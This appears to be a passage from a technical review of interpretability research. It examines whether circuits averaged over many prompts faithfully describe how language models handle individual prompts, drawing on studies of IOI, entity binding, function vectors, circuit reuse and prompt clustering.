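*Failure by Interference* divides its task by the number of closing parentheses the model must supply, from one to four. For example, "print(str(str(123" needs three, which the model has to produce as a single token. All seven models handled one and two parentheses perfectly, but most did badly on three and four.

The study scored each component by whether its own output favoured the right token over the other three. Most of the accurate components were accurate on only one of the four sub-tasks. In CodeLlama-7B, 27 heads scored at least 70% on exactly one sub-task, six on two, and one on all four.

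Components can appear to alternate across prompts even when each does the same thing every time. For example, a head that always favours one closing parenthesis would score 100% on the prompts that need one and 0% on the rest. The study found that components often promote a token whether or not it is right, which probably explains at least some of the apparent specialization.

The activity of other components does change with the prompt. Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama has an average activity of −1.04 on prompts that need one parenthesis and 1.29 on prompts that need four. Positive activity promotes the tokens for three and four parentheses, and negative activity promotes the token for one. Averaging its activity over both kinds of prompt would make the neuron look almost inactive, even though it supports the right answer on both. Its effect on the logit difference would also depend on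 the chosen wrong answer. On a prompt that needs four parentheses, it raises the logit of the right token relative to the token for one, but may not raise it relative to the token for three, which it also promotes.

To find out why the models fail, the researchers ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by up to 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on both three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%, so these heads must already have carried a useful signal on prompts the model got wrong. The outputs of sound and faulty components seem to add together on each prompt, with the balance changing between sub-tasks. The useful signal can also be redundant. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%.

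### Three ways to find who loves what

In entity binding, a model has to remember which things in a text belong together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found three mechanisms for this, which a pair of prompts can separate:

| | Original prompt | Alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First group | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second group | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
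| Third group | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth group | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The answer to the original is "tea". The researchers replaced the residual stream at its last token with the one from the alternative prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different output:

| Mechanism | Information carried over | Predicted answer |
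|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second group | Jam |
| Lexical | The answer is in Ann's group | Ale |
| Reflexive | The answer is at the word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive signal is a pointer to a word rather than the word itself. If the alternative prompt's answer is "cod", which isn't in the original prompt, the same patch doesn't make the model output "cod". Patching one layer later does, because the model has retrieved the word by then.

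With 20 groups, Gemma-2-2B relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. For the middle groups, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby groups, as if the model represented position only roughly.

The other two mechanisms help most in the middle, and their balance depends on where the answer comes within its group. If the answer comes last, as in "What does Tim love?", the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism. If it comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", the model uses the reflexive mechanism. The lexical mechanism can't work in that case because tokens can't attend to later ones, so "Tim" can't receive information from "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

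They also built a simple formula to predict the model's output. If the three mechanisms point to groups P, L and R, the score for group i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_lex (if i = L) + w_ref (if i = R)

N is a bell curve centred on group P, and its width σ grows towards the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also depend on the groups they point to. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predicted distributions averaged 0.95. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.5 from treating all groups as equally likely.

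The formula adds the mechanisms' contributions, with weights that depend on position. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted and tested it on averages over 150 patching experiments for each combination of P, L and R. If two answers average 50% probability each, the model may have split its probability evenly between them in every experiment, or it may have put all of it on one answer in half the experiments and on the other in the rest, and the score of 0.95 can't distinguish these cases.

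Another experiment suggests that the mechanisms coexist on a single prompt. When the lexical or reflexive signal pointed to a word that wasn't there, the model used position instead, so the positional signal was probably already present.

An ordinary heatmap of the residual stream would miss these shifts, since all three signals end up at the final token in the same layers. Looking at the earlier tokens helps separate them. In Gemma-2-2B, the reflexive information is in layers 6 to 12 at the tokens for the linked items, while the positional and lexical information is in layers 12 to 19.

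### Open-ended and multiple-choice questions

The same question can also come in different formats. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave models a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", followed by a new word to complete. Each of the seven relations appeared in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. The corrupted prompts had mismatched examples, such as "house → cold". The researchers patched each head's average activity from the clean prompts into the corrupted ones and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer.

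A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest average effects. Other researchers had often treated it as a representation of the relation itself. But in Llama 3.1 70B, which heads were important depended partly on the prompt format. Only three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, while six were in the top ten for multiple choice alone. Those six may matter only for multiple choice, though a head outside the top ten for a format could still have some effect there.

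Even the three shared heads had nearly orthogonal outputs on open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation. A head can therefore have a large effect in every format while sending a different signal in each. Similarly, name mover 9.9 receives different signals in the two name orders that Franco and colleagues compared.

Function vectors for antonyms had different effects on a new open-ended prompt depending on the format of the prompts they came from. For the word "salty", the vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because answers in that format begin with one.

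Patching between formats gave a more mixed result. Patching a single head's activity from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English ones raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23 on average, so the signals must share something useful despite being nearly orthogonal. In the opposite direction, the largest average effect was only 0.02. The open-ended signal may be wrong for multiple choice, or no single head may be enough to restore the answer in that format.

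Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output depends on the relation rather than the format. Summing these heads' outputs gave "concept vectors", which raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 percentage points, whichever format the vectors came from. None of the top five heads from this search was among the five with the largest average patching effects, so their role would be hard to see in an averaged heatmap.

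In Qwen 2.5 72B, the distribution of effects for one relation, matching a word to its category, had two peaks in the French and multiple-choice datasets. The researchers treated these two datasets as anomalies and left them out of the average, which didn't change the five highest-ranked heads. Two peaks could also mean that a head matters on some prompts and not on others.

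## Pooled circuits checked against individual prompts

Researchers usually present a pooled circuit as an account of how the model does a task, so it should also hold for individual prompts. One check is to find a separate circuit for each prompt and see whether the same components keep appearing. Another is to run the pooled circuit on each prompt and compare its output with the full model's.

### How often components recur

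In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked whether the same components recur across prompts. They used five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. For each task, they scored every head and MLP block on each of 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. Each circuit has 24 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3-4B.

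The consensus set S_P contains every component that appears in at least P% of the per-prompt circuits. Reuse@P is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to this set:

Reuse@P = average over prompts of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where C_i is the circuit for prompt i. Suppose there are four prompts, and each has a circuit of three components:

| Circuit | Share in S_50 | Share in S_75 | Share in S_100 |
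|---|---|---|---|
| U, V, W | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| U, V, X | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| U, V, Y | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| U, W, Z | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Reuse@P** | **75%** | **58%** | **33%** |

U appears in all four circuits, V in three and W in two, so the consensus set shrinks from three components to one as P rises from 50% to 100%.

At P = 50%, the median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with relevance patching (RelP), another gradient-based method. Components that appear on fewer than half of the prompts therefore make up only about 11% of a typical EAP-IG circuit. If each circuit were a random 10% of the components, almost no component would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be zero. A component like the invented Head B, which acts on only 20% of prompts, is unlikely to be in the consensus set.

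This is the strongest evidence that prompts for one task mostly share the same large parts. Under EAP-IG, mean reuse fell to 60.8% at P = 85% and 38.5% at P = 100%. The P = 100% threshold is strict, however, because it excludes a component that misses the cutoff on even one prompt in 1,000.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a study of how to edit facts stored in a model, offers similar evidence. It compared the circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large across all 19,900 possible pairs, and the paired circuits overlapped substantially more than random sets of the same size.

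### Why large parts look consistent

Much of the reuse comes from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, they make up 4% of the components but 40% of the average EAP-IG circuit for addition. In Gemma 2 2B, the 26 MLP blocks fill on average 23.7 of the 24 places in an addition circuit. If EAP-IG picked 24 of the 26 blocks at random for each prompt, each block would appear in about 92% of the circuits, and Reuse@50% would be 100%. High reuse in this model is therefore weak evidence that it adds the same way on every prompt.

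An MLP block in these models contains thousands of neurons but gets a single score, so two prompts, or even two tasks, can use different neurons in the same block and still appear to share a component. Li and Subramani also suggest that the blocks do general work that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a useful internal form. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the consensus sets of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Across the models, removing another task's consensus set lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with a difference of only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG.

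Heads are less consistent across prompts than the overall figures suggest. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the average prompt's circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads, but the published circuit sizes imply that the consensus set at P = 50% has only about 29 heads. The consensus set can therefore include at most about 69% of the heads in an average circuit. The same calculation for IOI gives at most about 81%.

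When Li and Subramani scored individual MLP neurons instead, the median reuse at P = 50% was only 3.9% with EAP-IG and 4.5% with RelP, and it was effectively zero by P = 85%. This is unsurprising for arithmetic, since Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond only to particular ranges of numbers. The few neurons that did recur were much more specific to their task. Removing them lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did.

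High reuse doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through its training and found that reuse at P = 95% was highest within the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, when accuracy on most tasks was still near chance. High reuse also doesn't guarantee that the recurring components matter. On the true-or-false task, removing them did little more harm than removing a random set with the same mix of heads and blocks.

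### Two attribution methods, two circuits

For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP consensus sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. The EAP-IG sets for two different tasks were more alike, at 0.56. If each set had 24 components, these similarities would mean about 9 and 17 shared components, respectively.

EAP-IG estimates the output's sensitivity to each component by averaging gradients over several points, while RelP makes one backward pass on the corrupted prompt, using modified rules that treat attention weights as fixed. RelP therefore gives a component no credit for redirecting a later head's attention, which is how the S-inhibition heads work in IOI. This probably explains part of the disagreement between the two methods. The mix of components also differs. In Gemma 2 2B, heads make up 39% of the RelP consensus set for addition and none of the EAP-IG set.

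Each method can still repeat its own errors across prompts. If a method always scored MLP blocks too high, that would raise Reuse@P just as a shared mechanism would. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also cautions that a recovered circuit may not uniquely identify the mechanism behind it.

### What a recurring component does

Even a component that both methods select on every prompt may do different things on different prompts. Name mover 9.9, discussed earlier, receives different signals in the two name orders. Li and Subramani describe another example, head 18 in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B, which is in the consensus sets of all six tasks. At the final token, it gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition prompts and 47% to the names in IOI prompts. The head could have one general role, fetching whatever the task is about, but it fetches different information in the two tasks.

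To look inside the components, they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Average reuse at P = 50% was 17.3% for features, 9.4% for neurons, and at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. On IOI, 256 features appeared in at least half of the per-prompt circuits, and removing them all left accuracy at 100%. But removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, dividing its probability by at least 160,000.

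They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a prompt's own top 10% contains more than 1,000 features, at least four times as many as the shared set. Also, if the model represents "Mary" and "John" with different features, prompts with different answers will use different features even if the model follows the same procedure.

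### Noise in per-prompt circuits

Wu and Barez (2025) found in *Query Circuits* that a circuit identified on one prompt often isn't a good description of what the model does there, contrary to what these comparisons assume. They used EAP-IG to select 1,000 of GPT-2 small's connections for IOI. Circuits found on single prompts recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while a pooled circuit of the same size recovered about 65% of its performance on the whole dataset. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average of per-prompt scores, but a circuit made for one prompt ought to have an advantage on that prompt.

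Wu and Barez offer two explanations. The first is that gradients are noisy, so a connection that carries irrelevant information can get a high score on one prompt, and averaging across prompts dilutes these accidental high scores. The second is that the scores ignore how connections work in combination.

The remedy is to find one circuit on the original prompt and nine more on related prompts, then keep whichever is most faithful on the original. For IOI, the related prompts were nine random ones from the same dataset. This worked much better than using the circuit found on the original prompt, so the best description of how the model handles one IOI prompt may come from a different prompt.

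In one example, with 500 connections per circuit, 66 connections appeared in the pooled circuit and all the circuits for the prompt. Another 23 were missing only from the circuit found on the prompt itself. So the model may still use a connection on a prompt even if that prompt's circuit doesn't include it. This noise lowers Reuse@P, so it can't explain the high figures for heads and blocks, but it may explain some of the low figures for neurons.

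### Faithfulness on single prompts

Miller and colleagues tested pooled circuits one prompt at a time. They ran the published IOI circuit under mean ablation and measured what percentage of the full model's logit difference it recovered on each prompt. The interquartile range was as wide as 50 percentage points. If such a range were centred on the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported, half of the prompts would fall below 62% or above 112%.

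The few extreme outliers can't explain this spread, because they hardly affect the interquartile range. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well.

Wu and Barez propose a score that extreme values can't distort:

score = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

Here "model" and "circuit" are the outputs of the full model and the circuit on the clean prompt, and "corrupted" is the full model's output on the corrupted prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the three values are −0.04, 0.10 and −0.16. The usual percentage is over 200%, but the new score is 0 because the circuit's output is further from the model's clean output than the corrupted output is. Overshooting and undershooting by the same amount give the same score, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel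 when scores are averaged. But moderate and huge errors can both score 0.

Recovery was consistently higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. This fits the evidence that GPT-2 small handles the two orders partly in different ways, and that the published circuit covers BABA better. The gap could also arise because recovery is measured as a fraction of the full model's logit difference. If the circuit loses 0.5 logits on every prompt, and the full model's logit difference is 4 on BABA prompts and 3 on ABBA prompts, recovery would be 87.5% on BABA and 83.3% on ABBA. Sampling also adds noise, which *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates can shift average faithfulness by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points on sequence-completion tasks with 200 test prompts.

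The scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Recovery rose when Miller and colleagues averaged the replacement activity over more prompts, and fell when they took it from a single prompt. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%. A low score on one prompt can therefore reflect the replacement activity as much as components missing from the circuit.

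Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit for the docstring task, in which a small four-layer model has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The probability that this circuit gave the right answer varied widely between prompts, so the spread isn't unique to IOI.

### Looking for the worst prompts

For safety-critical uses, the worst cases may matter more than the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for them in the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits. They compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

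divergence = Σ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability the circuit gives it, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the two outputs are identical. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 1 in 150, and a divergence of 10 would mean about 1 in 22,000.

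For each task they took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all one million pairs. The connections outside the circuit carried activity from the corrupted prompt, so a sentence about a kiss in a restaurant could receive activity from a sentence about a drink in a garden. They also ran a matched version in which both prompts had the same object and place, as in the original IOI dataset.

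| Task and pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than, free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

A small sample can easily miss rare failures, so they also calculated how many pairs a researcher needs. To get a safe upper estimate of the 99th percentile, the researcher can use a slightly higher percentile of the sample, such as the 99.5th. This estimate is too low only if at least 99.5% of the sample falls below the true 99th percentile. The number of sampled values below it follows a binomial distribution, so for n independent samples

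P(estimate is high enough) = F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution, p is 0.99 and ε is the safety margin, 0.005. With 1,049 samples the probability is 95%. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts, so Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count them as 1,000 samples, which gives about 93%. The guarantee covers the percentile but not the maximum, and it applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Their IOI dataset had only eight possible objects.

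The Greater-Than circuit did best, and its worst cases were predictable. In the free pairing, they paired late years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings, with corrupted prompts ending in 01, which allow almost any. The circuit's top answer still matched the model's in all ten of the worst pairs. In the matched version, the model tended to continue "from the year 1520 to 15" with round numbers such as 30, whereas the circuit favored 21. Both answers are valid, but the circuit misses part of how the model selects between them.

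For IOI, six of the ten worst free pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. When Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the extreme divergences were especially high for romantic objects. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts and become active when such an object appears. Such a component would resemble Head B, and a pooled circuit could easily leave it out.

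The ten worst pairs share prompts, however, so they are not independent. One corrupted prompt appears in five of them, and one clean prompt, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss, appears in four. In all ten, the right answer is a typically female name and the corrupted prompt contains only typically male names. The gender mismatch could therefore contribute to the failures, along with the object.

### The objection to free pairing

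The main objection is that free pairing disrupts more than the circuit is meant to explain. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how the model chooses between two names, and their corrupted prompts left the rest of the sentence unchanged. If the activity outside the circuit comes from a sentence with a different object and place, the circuit may fail for reasons unrelated to that choice. In several of the worst pairs, the circuit's top prediction was "them" rather than either name.

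Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that none of the roles Wang and colleagues describe depends on the object or the place. The model can find the right name without either, and the corrupted prompts still follow the task's template. If the account were complete, changing these details outside the circuit should do no harm.

Free pairing is a fair test of the claim that the object is irrelevant, but it is much stricter than the test the circuit originally had to pass. Mean divergence on IOI falls from 5.15 with free pairs to 0.59 with matched pairs, so most of it came from the free pairing. The median with free pairs was 5.12, so the circuit did badly on typical pairs, not just a few.

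Some of the free-pairing divergences are hard to reconcile with the outputs listed beside them. In one of the ten worst IOI pairs, "Erica" is the top prediction of both the model and the circuit, and the model strongly favours it over every other token. The divergence listed for this pair is 13.35, which would normally require the circuit to give "Erica" a tiny probability. The outputs listed for the matched pairs are consistent with their divergences.

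The matched results are better evidence of what an average can hide. The divergence was below 2.5 on 99% of pairs, but the worst was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In all ten of the worst matched pairs listed, the model gives the right name and the circuit confidently gives the repeated one. Seven of the ten involve a kiss or a necklace, though these are only two of the eight objects, and this time the corrupted prompt has the same object as the original.

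Even matched pairs can leak information from the corrupted prompt. In three of the five worst pairs, the corrupted prompt happens to contain the repeated name. For example, the clean prompt has Jacob giving Stephen a necklace, the corrupted one begins with "Jacob and Kelly", and the circuit outputs "Jacob". Running each clean prompt with many corrupted ones would help to show whether the circuit or the corrupted prompt causes the failure. If a clean prompt fails with nearly all of them, the circuit is probably missing something, but if it fails with only a few, their content is the more likely cause.

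### Reproducing the model's mistakes

In those matched cases, the model is right and the circuit is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found the circuit choosing the right name on prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one. GPT-2 small makes these errors so rarely that a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it more than 99% of the time.

The published circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.956, on a scale where 1 matches the full model, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the errors under mean ablation. Circuits from three automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, although these methods are designed to match the full model's output rather than the right answer. The best of the three kept 6,498 connections, a fifth of the model's connections.

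The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce so few of them. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in one automated search, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Errors were common on the harder science questions, where Gemma 2 2B got 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit wrong. On new questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

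Some of these gaps arise because errors have narrow margins. For Llama-3.1-8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors. Among right answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors, it matched only 46.7%. But on IOI, the gap remained for every circuit and type of ablation after the same adjustment.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors as well as it reproduces the correct answers. On the docstring task, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation. Its faithfulness was 0.651, while the published docstring circuit scored 1.017 but reproduced 35.8% of the errors. Choosing between the two by average faithfulness would favour the circuit that fails to reproduce most of the model's errors.

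## Grouping prompts before averaging

A pooled circuit can score well on every kind of prompt in a dataset simply because it contains the connections that each kind needs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), shows this by mixing two unrelated tasks. It proposes sorting prompts by their connection scores and finding a separate circuit for each group.

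### One circuit for two tasks

The clearest example uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on two tasks. One is addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other is entity binding, which here means naming the object in one of the boxes after the prompt lists which object is in each.

Rai and colleagues built three datasets of 600 prompts: one with only addition, one with only entity binding, and one with half of each. They scored connections with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% (roughly 50,000 of about a million) as the circuit for each dataset, and tested each circuit on 200 new prompts per task. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, 0 means it does no better than the corrupted baseline, and a negative score means it does worse.

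| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit handles both. It even scores higher on entity binding than the circuit found on entity binding alone.

Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed circuit contains 43% of the addition circuit's connections and 83% of the binding circuit's. Less than half of the addition circuit is evidently enough for the full score on addition, which leaves room for most of the binding circuit.

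This result follows from averaging, because in an equal mixture a connection's mean score is halfway between its means on the two tasks. A connection that matters for only one task, whether addition or entity binding, loses half its score, but the strong ones still outrank most of the rest. If the limit on circuit size is strict, averaging can drop a component like the invented Head B, which acts on a minority of prompts. If the limit is generous, the components for both kinds of prompt are kept and appear as one circuit.

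Faithfulness can't reveal such a mixture because it measures only whether the circuit can reproduce the model's output. Connections that serve the other task needn't lower the score. Checking each prompt separately wouldn't help, since the mixed circuit can do well on every prompt. The researchers knew that this dataset contained two tasks, but if a model used two mechanisms for one task, the score wouldn't reveal it.

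The result holds for other tasks and models. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG to test ten combinations of a model and two tasks. No half-and-half circuit scored below 0.46 on either task, while 13 of the 20 scores for single-task circuits on the other task were below 0.30. In GPT-2 small, they paired IOI with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while the half-and-half circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Ablating every connection directly, without gradients, gave a half-and-half circuit that scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

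The two tasks don't need equal shares of the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as the dedicated circuit when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and equally faithful at 40%.

A pooled circuit may combine two mechanisms or leave one out, depending on how the researcher scores the connections. With plain EAP, the half-and-half circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively covered only addition.

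### Transfer between versions of a task

To test whether ordinary datasets contain such mixtures, which combining two tasks on purpose can't show, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of four tasks (IOI, entity binding, arithmetic and sequence completion). They found a circuit for each version that a model could do reasonably well. They compared only versions that differed in one respect, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence, the order of the names, or whether the people are called "Mary" and "John" or "Person X" and "Person Y".

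To test whether the circuit for version i works on version j, they compared it with the circuit found on version j itself:

shortfall(i → j) = faithfulness of circuit j on prompts j − faithfulness of circuit i on prompts j

A small shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts. To estimate the size of such chance differences, they resampled each version's 200 test prompts twice, with replacement, and measured how much the faithfulness of that version's own circuit differed between the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They counted transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two versions' floors.

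Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The researchers treat only those 7 as evidence that a model may use distinct mechanisms. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, because its eight question positions alone yield 28 pairs per model. The counts therefore describe entity binding much better than they do the other tasks.

Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret. The name orders in GPT-2 small are an example. The table gives faithfulness for circuits found with EAP-IG and with direct ablation:

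| Circuit found on | EAP-IG, tested on ABBA | EAP-IG, tested on BABA | Direct, tested on ABBA | Direct, tested on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The BABA circuit does about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit does, but the ABBA circuit does much worse than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts. BABA prompts might need all the connections that ABBA prompts need, plus others. Alternatively, both orders might use the same connections, some of which the search missed on ABBA prompts. The ABBA circuit from EAP-IG scores only 0.59 on its own prompts, so it may well be incomplete. That explanation is weaker for direct ablation, where the ABBA circuit scores 0.87 on its own prompts and still does poorly on BABA prompts. Even when a circuit transfers well, the shared connections may carry different signals for the two orders.

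When a circuit scores poorly on its own prompts, other circuits can also match it more easily. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for entity binding with three items scores only 0.41 on its own prompts. The two-item circuit scores 0.82 on those three-item prompts, so it transfers easily. The three-item circuit fails to transfer to the two-item prompts, but it was unlikely to succeed given how little of its own data it explains.

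### The seven pairs that fail both ways

Three of the seven pairs compare IOI prompts that use names with IOI prompts that use letters, one pair in each model. A fourth, in Llama, compares IOI prompts with three people to prompts with an extra sentence in the middle. The other three involve the last of eight positions in entity binding. In Qwen, circuits don't transfer in either direction between the last position and the third or fourth, and the same is true of the last and first positions in Llama. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that the balance of mechanisms for entity binding changes with position.

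The evidence is stronger for some pairs than for others. In Llama, the first-position circuit scores 0.52 on last-position prompts, whose own circuit scores 0.91, and the reverse shortfall is 18 points. In Qwen, the third-position circuit falls short just as clearly on last-position prompts, scoring 0.39 against 0.93 for their own circuit. The last-position circuit scores 0.96 on third-position prompts and fails only because their own circuit scores 1.08. A perfect match is 1, so the last-position circuit reproduces the model more closely there. For the fourth and last positions, one shortfall is 5.9 points, just above the floor of 5.3.

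The noise floor also accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Repeating the circuit search on different prompts would change the circuit itself. Rai and colleagues found that circuits from two separate halves of the same version had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.58. The similarity among the seven pairs ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, so the circuits differ more than resampling alone would explain, but much of the difference would appear even between prompts of the same kind.

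### Sorting prompts by their connection scores

Comparing versions requires the researcher to guess in advance which differences matter. Data-driven circuit discovery, the method that Rai and colleagues propose, instead looks for groups in the per-prompt scores:

1. Use EAP-IG to score every connection on each prompt. This gives one long list of numbers per prompt, with about 32,000 entries for GPT-2 small.
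2. For each prompt, rank the connections by absolute score and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total. Replace the scores with 1 for connections in the set and 0 for the rest.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of connections that vary most between prompts.
4. Divide the prompts into K groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each prompt to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
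5. Choose K by comparing how compact the groups are with how compact they would be if the points were spread evenly over the same range.
6. Average the scores within each group and select one circuit per group.

Here is an invented example with six prompts and four connections:

| Prompt | Connection 1 | Connection 2 | Connection 3 | Connection 4 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
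| 2 | 5 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| **Mean** | **5.33** | **2.00** | **2.33** | **0.33** | |

On prompt 2, the first two connections account for 99.5% of the total, so step 2 removes the third connection. On prompt 3, the first two account for only 90%, so the fourth stays.

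With so few columns, step 3 is unnecessary. For K = 2, the best division puts prompts 1 to 3 in one group and 4 to 6 in the other. Prompts 3 and 6 both use connection 4, but prompt 3 is grouped with prompts 1 and 2 because it matches them on connections 2 and 3.

A pooled circuit with three connections would contain connections 1, 2 and 3 and do well on all six prompts, like the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding. With only two connections, it would contain 1 and 3 and leave out connection 2, which has a slightly lower mean, even though prompts 1 to 3 depend on it. Grouping the prompts first gives a circuit with connections 1 and 2 for prompts 1 to 3, and another with connections 1 and 3 for prompts 4 to 6.

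Step 2 stops a few very large scores from dominating the comparison, but it also discards the relative sizes of the scores. A connection that accounts for 2% of a prompt's total counts as much as one that accounts for 60%, so two prompts that use the same connections in very different proportions would look identical.

### Comparison with random groups

The first test used about 1,000 prompts from several tasks, with 60% for finding the groups and their circuits and the rest for validation and testing. Without information about which task each prompt came from, the method found seven groups in GPT-2 small, seven in Qwen and eleven in Llama, and every group contained prompts from only one task. Some groups covered only part of a task. In GPT-2 small, IOI prompts with two people, three people and letters went into separate groups.

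This test is fairly easy. An addition problem and a sentence about a trip to the store share almost no words, so a method that used only the text could probably separate them too.

To measure what the grouping adds, Rai and colleagues also divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. They first scored both sets of circuits by "best-of-K" faithfulness, which takes the highest score among the K circuits on each test prompt. With circuits containing 5% of the connections in GPT-2 small, the data-driven circuits scored 0.86 and a single pooled circuit scored 0.64. But the circuits from random groups also did much better than the single circuit, sometimes as well as the data-driven ones.

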